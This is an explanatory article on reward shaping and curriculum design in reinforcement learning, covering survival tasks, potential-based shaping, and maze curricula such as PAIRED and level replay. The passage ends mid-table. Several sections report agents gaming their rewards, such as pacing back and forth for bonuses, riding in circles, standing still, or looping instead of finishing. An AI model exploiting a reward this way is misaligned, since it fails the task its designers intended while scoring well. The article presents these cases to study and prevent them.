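# Curriculum learning for tasks without a defined success state

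## Tasks with and without a success state

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Learning a hard task from scratch can be very slow, so trainers often give small extra rewards for progress (reward shaping) and order tasks from easy to hard (a curriculum). A success state is a state that the training software can detect and that counts as completing the task. Both methods work best on tasks that have a success state, but many tasks don't.

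An agent that has to find the exit of a maze has a success state, which is reaching the exit. Its trainer can run it a hundred times, count how often it gets out and how many steps it needs, and watch both numbers improve. An agent that has to stay alive in a simulated wilderness with food, cold nights and predators has no such state. Its trainer can record when it dies, but an agent that lasted 900 steps last week and 1,000 steps this week may simply have met fewer wolves. If the agent is still alive when the simulation stops, that shows only that it hasn't failed yet. Recording deaths also doesn't show whether the agent stored food for the winter or sat in a hole.

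### How an agent learns from reward

At every time step the agent observes the state of its environment (where it stands, what is nearby) and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives out a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions from what it observes. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. Later rewards usually count for less:

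G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps later counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task never stops. Other tasks consist of separate attempts, called episodes, and after each one a reset returns the agent to a starting state.

Small choices in the reward matter even in a maze. If the agent gets 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, every policy that eventually gets out has a return of 1, whether it takes 20 steps or 20,000, so the agent has no incentive to get faster. A reward of −1 for every step before the exit fixes this, but it does not help an agent that has never found the exit, which collects −1 wherever it goes and learns nothing about which direction to take. Shaping and curricula both address that problem.

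### Extra rewards and easier tasks

In a maze, reward shaping could mean a small bonus for each step that brings the agent closer to the exit. The agent may learn to collect the bonus and neglect the task. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them and still lose the game. One form of added reward provably never changes which policy is best, but the trainer still has to know what counts as closer to the goal.

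A curriculum changes the tasks and can leave the reward unchanged. Animal trainers have long worked this way and, confusingly, also call it "shaping". In machine learning the idea goes back at least to Jeffrey Elman, who reported in 1993 that a neural network learned a simple grammar when its resources started small and grew. Later researchers seriously questioned that conclusion. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, named the practice and tested it on a network that sorted small grey images into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. In the curriculum runs, the network first saw only squares, circles and equilateral triangles, and then switched to the full variety. They tried several switching points, with 20 random starts for each, and the lowest error came from spending half of the maximum training time on the easy shapes. A network trained on both sets mixed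 together did significantly worse, so the extra examples alone cannot explain the gain. Training on the easy shapes alone also gave poor results.

Bengio and colleagues formally define a curriculum as a sequence of training distributions that become steadily more varied and end at the target distribution, the examples on which the learner finally has to do well. They assume that such a target exists, and they use test error on it to judge whether the curriculum helped.

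The same holds for agents that act. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) opens with Quick Chess, a series of games that prepares children for chess. The child starts with pawns on a 5×5 board, then gets a king to protect, then more pieces and larger boards, until the last game is chess itself. The survey defines a curriculum as a graph of training experience in which every path ends at one final node. Its usual measures all concern the final task: how soon the agent reaches a set level there, how well it starts, how well it ends up and how much reward it gathers along the way. Narvekar and colleagues formalize episodic tasks because tasks in curriculum learning typically terminate, but they add that most of their treatment extends to discounted tasks without an end.

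Curriculum learning involves creating intermediate tasks, ordering them, and transferring what the agent has learned from one to the next. Any of these steps can go wrong. For example, a badly chosen easy task can make the agent worse at the hard one, which researchers call negative transfer. A curriculum that adapts during training also needs some measure of the agent's performance, whatever its rule for choosing tasks.

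### Three kinds of task

Mazes, races with a finish line and chess all have a success state. Many language tasks do too, because software can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer or run code against tests. Success is clearly defined in these tasks even when the agent is very bad at them.

Other tasks have a score that can always rise. Some old Atari video games work like this once an agent plays them well. According to *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), *Atlantis* is one of the games in which a trained agent never dies, so researchers end the episode after a fixed time, often 30 minutes of play. Good agents then all reach the same ceiling, and their scores can no longer be meaningfully compared. In *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks* (2018), an agent scored 3.24 million points in *Atlantis* under the standard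 limit on episode length and 62 million after the experimenters removed it. Most of that difference probably came from longer playing time rather than better play. A score that can always rise is informative early in training, but at some point it stops being so, and the trainer cannot tell from the score alone when that happens.

A trainer can turn any score into a success state by setting a threshold, such as 10,000 points or 1,000 steps alive. This is often useful, but the task itself doesn't define the threshold, and an agent that reaches it isn't rewarded for improving further.

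People do not agree on how to score a third group of tasks, of which writing a good story is the clearest example. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes success in open-ended language tasks as ambiguous and multidimensional, since many answers can be valid and an answer can satisfy one part of a request while failing another. The paper therefore recommends assessing validity, task completion and presentation quality separately, so that different failures do not all receive the same low score. This helps with diagnosis, but someone still has to decide how much each part is worth before an agent can maximise an overall score.

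### Staying alive

A task scored by survival time can end in failure, since death is easy to detect, but it has no success state because the score can always rise.

The usual reward is 1 for every step the agent stays alive. This reward is well defined. An agent that lives for T steps has a return of (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which grows with T, but by less with each step. With γ = 0.99 the return can never exceed 100, and an agent that dies after 500 steps already has 99.3. Living ten times as long would add less than 1%. Two agents that live equally long also get the same return, however differently they behave. If no policy ever led to death, every policy would get the same constant reward, and an agent could learn nothing from it.

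Experiments with walking robots show how agents respond to a reward that gives them so little guidance. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained a simulated two-legged walker with a bonus of 0, 1 or 5 for each step on which it had not fallen, in addition to the other reward terms. With no bonus, the walker tended to fall forward, and a basic walking gait was too difficult to discover. With a bonus of 5, it stood still. A bonus of 1 clearly worked best. The experiment covered one body, one learning algorithm and three settings, so these values will not carry over to other robots, but one would expect a robot to stand still when staying upright earns more reward than moving. Robotics researchers still use a constant survival bonus as a supporting term. In *HuMBLE* (2026), a robot receives a fixed survival reward at each step and a separate reward for following movement commands, which give it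 the direction missing from the survival reward.

When a task does have an end, the same constant can give an agent more reward for not finishing. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, distinguish "survival-based" from "task-based" environments and analyse an agent in a task-based one that earns a positive reward R for every move that matches an expert's. The final matching move earns R and ends the episode. Just before that move, the agent can instead begin alternating forever between a wrong move, which earns nothing, and a matching move, which earns R. The discounted return from looping is at least as high as that from finishing whenever γ ≥ 1 − γ², that is, for any γ above about 0.618. At γ = 0.99, looping returns about 50 times as much as the final move.

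Negative rewards create the opposite problem, because the agent benefits from ending the episode as fast as it can. Jena and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds where touching lava or opening the wrong door also ended the episode, and agents with negative rewards settled on poor policies. So choosing even the sign of a constant reward requires knowing whether the end of an episode is desirable.

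In *On Reward Function for Survival*, Yoshida (2016) objects that most earlier studies of survival used hand-made rewards with no guarantee of the intended behaviour, and proposes maximising the probability of staying alive over many steps. At each step, the agent's chance of surviving to the next depends on its physical condition, and the reward is the logarithm of that chance. The expected sum of these rewards is a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability of surviving throughout, so an ordinary learning algorithm can raise the bound.

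In Yoshida's test, an agent on a 3×3 grid had a battery level E between 0 and 100, which dropped with every step and rose when the agent ate the right object. The battery's part of the reward was −(E − 60)²/1000, which is 0 at a level of 60 and −1.6 at a level of 20. This reward starts falling well before the agent dies, whereas a reward of 1 per step stays the same until death. The task still has no success state, because the agent has to keep maintaining its battery level. The reward also depends on a formula for the chance of survival that the designer wrote, including the ideal level of 60, and nobody has such a formula ready for a rich world with weather, enemies and tools.

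### Two meanings of "open-ended"

Tasks without a usable success state are open-ended because they have no finish. Many researchers instead use "open-ended" to describe a process that keeps producing new things. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, call a process open-ended for an observer if, however long it has been running, it will later produce something new to that observer. The products can be behaviours, goals or whole learning problems. The definition is deliberately weak. A process that sets the goals of counting to 1, to 2, to 3 and so on meets it if the observer regards each goal as new.

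Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) set a stricter condition for open-endedness in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. A system's products must keep becoming harder to predict for an observer whose knowledge stays fixed, but easier to predict for one who studies the earlier products. This excludes a television showing random noise, because after a while there is nothing left to learn from it. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, meets the condition because its successive policies surprised experts who could still learn from them.

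An open-ended process can run on a task with a success state, such as Go, which has a clear winner. An agent can also face an open-ended task without continuing to do anything new. For example, an agent whose task is to survive might sit in a hole and repeat the same behavior after the first hour. Novelty is also no substitute for a measure of progress. Sigaud and colleagues say the main limitation of their definition is that it does not imply any improvement in performance, and they point out that agents that set their own goals may have no common basis for comparison. One remedy they discuss is to let the agent explore without guidance and then test it on tasks from the same environment.

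In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) base their definition on reward. They consider the minimum information about the environment that an agent needs to reach a given level of expected reward, and they call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep raising that quantity at a steady rate. Their analysis covers only bandits, which are simple problems where the agent repeatedly makes the same kind of choice. If the number of possible actions is finite, the information needed can't exceed the logarithm of that number, so the problem is not open-ended. Some problems with infinitely many actions and unlimited rewards are not open-ended either, while one with bounded rewards is. This fits the *Atlantis* scores, where a total can climb for hours without the agent needing to learn anything more. The definition requires a reward, and there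 is no agreed reward for a story.

### Three questions for any task

Whether shaping or a curriculum can help with a given task comes down to three questions.

- **Can the training software recognise success?** In the maze it can. In the wilderness it can recognise only death.
- **Can the trainer measure progress while training is still running?** Success rates and distance to the exit serve in the maze. Survival time serves for a while, until most agents outlive the episode or discounting flattens the differences.
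- **Does skill on an easy version carry over to a harder one?** Small mazes may teach a way of searching that works in large ones. A wilderness without predators may teach an agent to wander about at night, and that habit would kill it once the predators return.

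## Mazes: rewarding progress toward a known exit

The most obvious shaping bonus, a reward for getting closer to the exit, fails even in mazes, which seem ideal for reward shaping because software can detect the exit and measure the agent's distance from it.

An agent starts in a straight corridor, five steps from the exit. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other step. The discount factor γ is 0.99. To speed up learning, the trainer adds a bonus of 0.1 for each step that brings the agent closer to the exit, with no penalty for stepping back.

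An agent that walks straight out gets five bonuses, worth 0.1 × (1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) ≈ 0.49 after discounting. It also gets the exit reward, worth γ⁴ ≈ 0.96 because it arrives with the fifth step. Its return is about 1.45. An agent that paces forward and back forever gets the bonus on every other step, which adds up to

0.1 × (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 0.1 / (1 − γ²) ≈ 5.03.

Pacing earns more than three times as much reward as leaving, so an agent that learns well will never leave. In this corridor, a bonus below about 0.021 would make leaving more rewarding than pacing. But that limit depends on the corridor's length and the discount factor (at γ = 0.999 it is about 0.002), so the trainer would have to recalculate it for every maze.

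Randløv and Alstrøm made this mistake in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), where they trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first attempts, they rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles around the starting point with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen quotes their account in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). An agent steering a boat in a racing game later did something similar to earn points.

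### Rewarding the change in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a repair. The trainer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, as a rough estimate of how good it is to be there. For each move from s to the next state s′, the agent then receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the corridor, the potential is −0.1 times the distance to the exit, so it is −0.5 at the start and 0 at the exit. The first step forward now earns 0.99 × (−0.4) + 0.5 = 0.104, and stepping back loses 0.095.

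To see what this does over a whole episode, follow an agent through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. Its extra rewards, with discounting, are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to every potential in between (mathematicians call this a telescoping sum), and all that remains is

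γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the agent reaches the exit, Φ(sₙ) is 0. If it never stops, γⁿ shrinks toward zero, and the first term vanishes as long as the potential is bounded, a condition that *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) includes in its statement of the theorem. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same constant, so the best policy doesn't change. When moves have random outcomes, the argument holds for each possible path and therefore for the average.

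In the corridor the constant is 0.5:

| Behaviour | Exit reward only | Plus 0.1 per step closer | Plus the change in potential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walks to the exit | 0.96 | 1.45 | 1.46 |
| Paces forever | 0 | 5.03 | 0.50 |
| Stands still forever | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Pacing still earns a net gain of about 0.01 for each step forward and back, but over an endless walk these gains add up to exactly 0.5, the same total that every other policy gets.

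Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward without this form can make a worse policy earn the most reward unless the trainer knows more about the environment. For example, a trainer who has measured the corridor can safely use a plain bonus of 0.02, but that bonus may favor a worse policy elsewhere.

An alternative is to give each milestone bonus only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) discusses this for rewards that a language model writes. The agent can't collect a one-time bonus repeatedly, but the bonus can still change which route the agent prefers. Bonuses that repeat at every step are worse, because they can make prolonging an episode more attractive than finishing it.

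Others have tried to convert arbitrary bonuses into the safe form. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues published such a conversion in 2015, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that it can still change the best policy. Their method instead shrinks the bonus to zero by the end of training.

### Why the potential must be zero at the end

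The cancellation leaves the term γⁿΦ(sₙ), which is harmless only if the potential is zero wherever an episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. For an agent next to both exits, in a state with potential 0, the first is worth 100 + 10γ and the second 1,000γ. The agent prefers the exit with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, which includes practically every discount factor in use.

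If the potential is zero at both exits, the agent loses on its last move whatever potential it gained along the way, so only the real rewards distinguish the exits.

The same rule applies to time limits, which are easier to overlook. Trainers usually stop an attempt after a fixed number of steps, and the agent's position at that point counts as an end state. Suppose the trainer of the corridor agent uses a potential of 1.5 minus 0.1 times the distance, sets it to zero at the exit, and stops each attempt after ten steps without setting the potential to zero where the agent stops. Walking out then returns about −0.04, while waiting one step short of the exit until time runs out returns about 0.27. Grześ points out that a state needs a potential of zero only in an attempt that ends there, and can keep its ordinary value in all others.

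### What the theorem does not provide

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward. If that reward is a guess at what the designer wants, shaping also preserves any errors in the guess. For the agent in the wilderness that gets 1 for every step alive, a potential based on stored food could help it learn to gather, and it could not gain extra reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the same berries. But an agent that sits in a hole would still score as well as one that builds a shelter and lives equally long, because policies that tie before shaping also tie afterwards. For the same reason, no potential can favour fast escapes from a maze where reaching the exit gives an undiscounted reward of 1.

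The theorem also doesn't help with choosing a potential. A potential of *plus* 0.1 times the distance to the exit has the right form too, even though it rewards the agent for walking away from the exit. The best policy is still the same, but the agent will probably take longer to find it.

The ideal potential of a state is the return that the best policy would get from there. Klassen explains that this potential makes learning easy, because the best achievable return under the shaped reward is then zero from every state. A trainer who knew these values would already have solved the task, but estimates can be good enough. Ng and colleagues tested a grid where each step gave a reward of -1 and one move in five went in a random direction. They reasoned that a typical move makes about 0.8 steps of progress, so they used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 as the potential. In another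 grid, the agent had to pick up numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag. Ng and colleagues report that such potentials can substantially reduce learning time.

Without a map, progress can be hard even to estimate. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) studies a model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The ideal potential would rise with each valid step and collapse at the first error. Since the potential's true values are unknown, the paper uses this ideal only as a guide to what a good reward should look like, and does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

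### Why a safe potential may still fail to help

Many learning algorithms keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return that follows each action in each state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that adding a potential-based reward leads to the same updates throughout training as adding the potential to the initial Q-values. So with this kind of shaping, the agent in effect starts with the trainer's estimate of each state's value and corrects it from experience.

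Some popular algorithms may not benefit from the extra reward. PPO, a standard method for training policies, usually judges an action by the rewards over many following steps. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) notes that the intermediate shaping terms then cancel without affecting learning, and uses a different algorithm for that reason. This cancellation makes the extra reward safe, but here it also removes most of the guidance the reward was meant to provide.

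Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that even the ideal potential can fail if the initial Q-values don't suit it. Their agent had to cross a 25×25 grid. Under the ideal potential, every best move earns 0 and every other move earns less. When all Q-values started at 1, each move turned out worse than the agent had estimated, so it had to try all of them before it could tell which was best. When they started at −1, a mediocre move tried early looked better than the moves the agent had not tried. The agent did not learn a good policy within 100,000 steps in either case. It learned fast when the Q-values started at 0, but its performance took a while to settle. Changing the starting value by 0.01 fixed that.

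Changing the initial Q-values is hard when a neural network produces them, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. Adding a constant to the potential of every state except the end states changes the reward for each ordinary step by a fixed amount, and they derive the constant that cancels the mismatch. On a grid where only the goal gave a reward, the agent needed the matching constant to reach the best policy within 250,000 steps.

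Results were mixed on a grid where each step gave a reward of −1. The matching constant for the potential is about −20, and since the potential has to be zero at the end of an episode, the last step adds a reward of roughly 20 wherever the agent is. In some runs the agent learned very quickly, but in others it got stuck returning to a spot where time had once run out. The theorem still holds, and an agent with unlimited time would eventually find the goal, but that doesn't help much when training is limited.

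A large positive potential can penalize progress. If it rises from 10 to 10.1 on a step toward the goal, the agent receives 0.99 × 10.1 − 10 = −0.001. Negative potentials reward every improvement, but also very small steps away from the goal. Müller and Kudenko show that any continuous potential gives some wrong signals of one kind or the other. They use potentials that grow exponentially, which make these signals rarer.

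More recent work tries to learn the potential. *APF+* (2025) learns it from information the agent collects while playing games. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to compare two pictures from a simulated robot's attempts and pick the one closer to a goal, such as an open drawer. A second model learns a potential from these choices. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, but the potential drops to zero there, so the total reward for the last step is 1 minus the potential of the previous state. The potential always stays below 0.9, which keeps that total positive.

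Small, cheap vision-language models often choose the wrong picture. If the learned score were the whole reward, the robot could learn the wrong behaviour from these mistakes. When the score is used as a potential, it can at worst slow learning, and in the experiments it still made learning faster. This is probably the most useful consequence of the theorem, since it lets a trainer use unreliable advice. But these tasks all have a success state, and the reward for reaching it comes from the environment, not from the model.

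A learned potential also changes during training. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee still holds when it does. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of twelve families of methods, Bahrpeyma (2026) says it is still unresolved how fast a shaping signal can change before it destabilises the learner.

### Tasks that never end

In *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020) extended the theorem to tasks that have no exit but do have a reward everyone accepts. They argue that discounting makes an agent in a continuing task give up long-term benefits for short-term ones, so they maximise the average reward per step instead. The extra reward is then the difference in potential, without γ. Over n steps these differences add up to the last potential minus the first, which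 becomes negligible when divided by a large n. If potentials differ by at most 0.5, shaping changes the average over 1,000 steps by at most 0.0005. Because their potential depends on actions as well as states, the agent has to add it back to its learned values before choosing an action.

The main test used a simulated robot that earned reward for finding things to clean. The trainer gave it advice such as "always stay in the kitchen" in a formal language, and a program turned the advice into a potential that shaped the robot's reward. A comparison robot had a "shield" that blocked any action against the advice. When only the kitchen needed cleaning, the shielded robot did well from the start, the shaped one soon caught up, and both learned much faster than a robot without advice. When parts of the corridor also needed cleaning, the shielded robot never discovered this, but the shaped one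 learned to sweep there.

Shaping did not always lead to the best behaviour. In a version where rubbish appeared only where a person was, the shaped robot fell short of the best possible average because its random exploratory moves repeatedly made it lose sight of the person.

So potential-based shaping needs a reward that the trainer is willing to see maximised, but not necessarily a success state. The amount of cleaning done per hour is such a reward, while the number of steps the agent survives in the wilderness may not be.

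### When distance to the exit misleads

In the corridor, getting closer to the exit always helps. But many mazes have dead ends that run right up to the exit, and an agent in one of them has to move away from the exit before it can reach it. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) built two mazes like this and evolved neural networks to steer a robot through them. Their algorithm, NEAT, repeatedly selects the highest-scoring networks, makes altered copies of them, and lets the networks grow.

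The experiment compared three ways of scoring a robot in a maze. The first was how close the robot finished to the exit. The second was novelty, the distance from the robot's final position to the nearest final positions of other robots, both current ones and an archive of earlier ones. The third was a random score, used as a control. A run counted as solved when a robot finished within five units of the exit.

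| Maze | Closeness to exit | Novelty | Random scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the exit worked no better than random scores. Robots got stuck in dead ends because every way out led through positions with a lower score. Novelty search didn't keep rewarding a dead end where many robots had already stopped, because it was no longer new. It was also faster in the medium maze, where it needed about 18,000 trials on average, compared with 56,000 when closeness was rewarded.

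The experiment does not contradict the theorem, because closeness was the whole score rather than an addition to a reward for getting out. If the same distance were used as a potential, reaching the exit would remain the best policy. But the agent would lose reward with every step out of the dead end, and it might never take enough of them to find the way round. A better potential would use the length of the walkable route instead of the straight-line distance, but computing that length requires a map of the maze, which is already enough to work out the solution.

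Novelty search needs outside knowledge too, because someone has to decide what counts as different. In a maze, the robot's final position is a natural choice. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the exit and searched for new distances, the search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. Recording the robot's position 200 times per trial worked about as well as recording it once.

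Walls also help novelty search, because they limit how many new places a robot can reach. When two outer walls were removed, a robot could always reach a new place by wandering into the empty space outside, and novelty search did not do significantly better than rewarding closeness to the exit. Curiosity rewards, a related idea in reinforcement learning, have the same problem in large worlds.

Even in novelty search, where the score did not depend on the exit, the experimenters had to check whether each robot had reached it. This was the method's only use of the success state. Without the check, the search would have continued past the solution, treating the exit as just another new place for a robot to stop.

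## Mazes: ordering tasks from easy to hard

An agent that has never found the exit of a large maze may still reach the exit of a smaller one by chance, or the exit of the large one if it starts close enough. A curriculum uses this by varying the maze or the starting point. The procedure that makes these choices, called the teacher, has to identify the maze from which the agent would currently learn the most.

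### Starting beside the exit

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents backwards from the goal. Some of their agents navigated, and others controlled a robot arm that had to put a ring on a peg or turn a key in a lock. A reward for bringing the ring closer to the bottom of the peg leads the arm to place the ring next to the peg, because it never learns to lift the ring over the top first. So they rewarded only success and moved the starting point instead. In a maze, the method works like this:

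1. The teacher places the agent at the exit and makes a few random moves. The positions along the way become possible starting points.
2. The agent trains from these starting points, and the teacher records how often it reaches the exit from each.
3. The teacher keeps the starting points with a success rate between two limits, such as 10% and 90%.
4. It makes more random moves from those points to find new ones, adds some older points so that the agent doesn't forget them, and goes back to step 2.

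The starting points spread outward from the exit as the agent improves. The teacher finds them by moving through the maze, so they are a short walk from the exit and never just across a wall from it. This should avoid the dead ends that trapped Lehman and Stanley's robots when they were scored only on closeness to the exit.

The method needs a known exit because the exit is the first starting point. It also needs software that can place the agent anywhere, and a world where random moves can lead from the exit to the other starting points and back. The wilderness has no finished state to start from, and an agent can't undo its own death. A trainer could start the agent in a well-stocked camp, but that would only make the early steps easier.

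### Regret and the second agent

A reverse curriculum as described here trains an agent on one maze. To prepare the agent for mazes it has never seen, the teacher has to vary the maze. The simplest way is domain randomisation, which draws mazes at random, but randomly scattered blocks rarely form corridors. A teacher that earns reward whenever the agent fails can wall in the exit, which makes the maze impossible to solve.

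*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) proposed rewarding the teacher for the agent's regret, the gap between the best possible return in a maze and the return the agent gets. If the exit is walled in, both returns are 0, so the teacher gets no reward. The best possible return is usually unknown, so the paper's method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent. The teacher places the starting point, the exit and then the blocks, and both agents try the maze several times. The reward for the teacher and the second agent is the second agent's best return minus the first agent's average return, and the first agent learns to reduce this difference.

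Maze experiments commonly give an agent that reaches the exit a reward of 1 minus 0.9 times the fraction of the time limit it used. With this reward, if the second agent gets out after 10% of the time and the first agent never does, the regret is 0.91. If the second agent needs 80% of the time instead, the regret is only 0.28. The teacher therefore gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the first agent can't yet solve. Once the first agent learns to solve it, the teacher has to find a harder one.

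Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on mazes that people had designed. In one called Labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED got out in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for agents whose teacher was rewarded only for making them fail and 0% for domain randomisation. In another maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%.

They also proved that an agent that minimises its largest regret will solve every solvable maze, if some policy can solve them all. The proof requires every outcome to be either a success or a failure, and the gap in reward between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the range of rewards within either group. The time-dependent reward above does not meet this condition, because rewards for success range from 0.1 to 1, a spread of 0.9, while the worst success beats a failure by only 0.1. A reward that falls no lower than 0.6 for a success would meet it.

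Survival time has no such gap, so regret can favour the wrong levels. Suppose an agent survives 5,000 of a possible 10,000 steps in a mild wilderness and 50 of a possible 300 in a harsh one. The regret is 5,000 in the mild wilderness and 250 in the harsh one. The teacher would choose the mild wilderness, although the agent achieves half of the possible survival time there and only a sixth in the harsh one.

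The proof also applies only if training reaches a point where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) argue that PAIRED is unlikely to reach that point with neural networks. They instead adjust the probabilities of drawing levels from a fixed set, and prove that this method converges to a locally optimal policy.

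### Replaying mazes that surprise the agent

A teacher that builds mazes is hard to train because it makes dozens of choices for each maze and gets a single reward at the end. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) avoided this by drawing levels at random and recording which ones were worth repeating.

Their score uses the agent's own predictions of its return. After each attempt, the teacher calculates the average size of the errors in these predictions, called the value loss. The value loss is small in a maze far beyond the agent's ability, because the agent predicts no return and gets none. It is also small in a maze the agent has mastered. Jiang and colleagues expected it to be largest in mazes that the agent solves only some of the time, which are the ones it should practise.

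The teacher ranks the levels by value loss and makes the chance of replaying each one proportional to 1 divided by its rank. With three levels, the chances are 55%, 27% and 18%. A score becomes outdated as the agent learns, so part of the choice depends on how long ago the agent last played the level. Suppose this part has a weight of 30%, and the agent last played the lowest-ranked level eight episodes ago and each of the other two one episode ago. The chance of replaying the lowest-ranked level then rises from 18% to 37%.

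Jiang and colleagues tested the method on Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games whose levels a program generates. The agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played levels they had not seen. The method significantly improved their results in 10 of the 16 games compared with choosing training levels at random.

The value loss can be calculated from any reward, so this rule does not strictly need a success state. But the argument for using it concerns tasks where the agent either succeeds or gets no reward. In a wilderness, the agent's predictions could also be far off because a wolf happened to appear.

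Later versions replaced the value loss with estimates of regret. One of them, positive value loss, counts only outcomes better than the agent predicted. Another, called MaxMC, is the highest return the agent has had on the level minus the return it predicts now. ACCEL, a 2022 extension of the method, also creates new levels by making small random changes to high-scoring ones.

### Following the agent's improvement

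A teacher can measure how fast the agent is improving instead of estimating what it could still gain. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) chooses tasks by how steep the agent's learning curve is, whether rising or falling, so the agent also returns to tasks it is starting to forget.

*Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), a study of agents in Minecraft, measures learning progress as the difference between two running averages. The fast one follows the agent's success rate on a task, and the slow one follows the fast one.

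Suppose an agent suddenly starts solving a maze half the time, and each update moves an average one tenth of the way toward its new input. After eight updates the fast average is 0.28 and the slow one is 0.11, so the learning progress is the difference, 0.17. After fifty updates the difference is only about 0.01, and the teacher selects other mazes. The Minecraft study also gives extra weight to tasks with a low success rate, because learning to do something 5% of the time is a bigger step than going from 95% to nearly 100%.

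This rule gives no guidance before the first success, when all the learning curves are flat. *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) studied such a teacher on three tasks of increasing difficulty, the easiest of which was opening a locked door. Before the agent had learned to open the door, it spent 66% of its training on the two harder tasks, about the same as if the tasks had been chosen at random. After it had learned the two easier tasks, it still spent 90% of its training on them.

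### Choosing mazes the agent sometimes solves

Learnability requires only the agent's current success rate p, and equals p(1 − p). In a maze where reaching the exit earns 1 and the best policy always gets out, regret is 1 − p, so the two are easy to compare:

| Success rate | Learnability | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |

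The factor p is the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from, and 1 − p is how much it can still improve. A maze the agent solves once in 20 attempts therefore scores the same as one it fails once in 20 attempts. Regret is highest in mazes the agent never solves, where it gets no successes to learn from.

Measuring a low success rate takes many attempts. If the true rate is 0.05, there is about a 60% chance that all of the first ten attempts fail, and the teacher will then give the maze a score of 0.

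Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, used learnability to check which levels the common regret estimates select. Their main test was JaxNav, in which a simulated robot uses a laser scanner to find its way across an 11-by-11-metre map. They took the best agent from Prioritized Level Replay with MaxMC and collected 2,500 maps, spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability, but it rose slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that maps the agent had already mastered ranked alongside useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robot predicts its return badly because it sees only a small part of the map.

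They also measured the agents' success rates on the maps that each method had selected, averaged over training and three runs:

| How the maps were chosen | Mean success rate | Mean learnability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level Replay, positive value loss | 85% | 0.01 |
| Level Replay, MaxMC | 84% | 0.02 |
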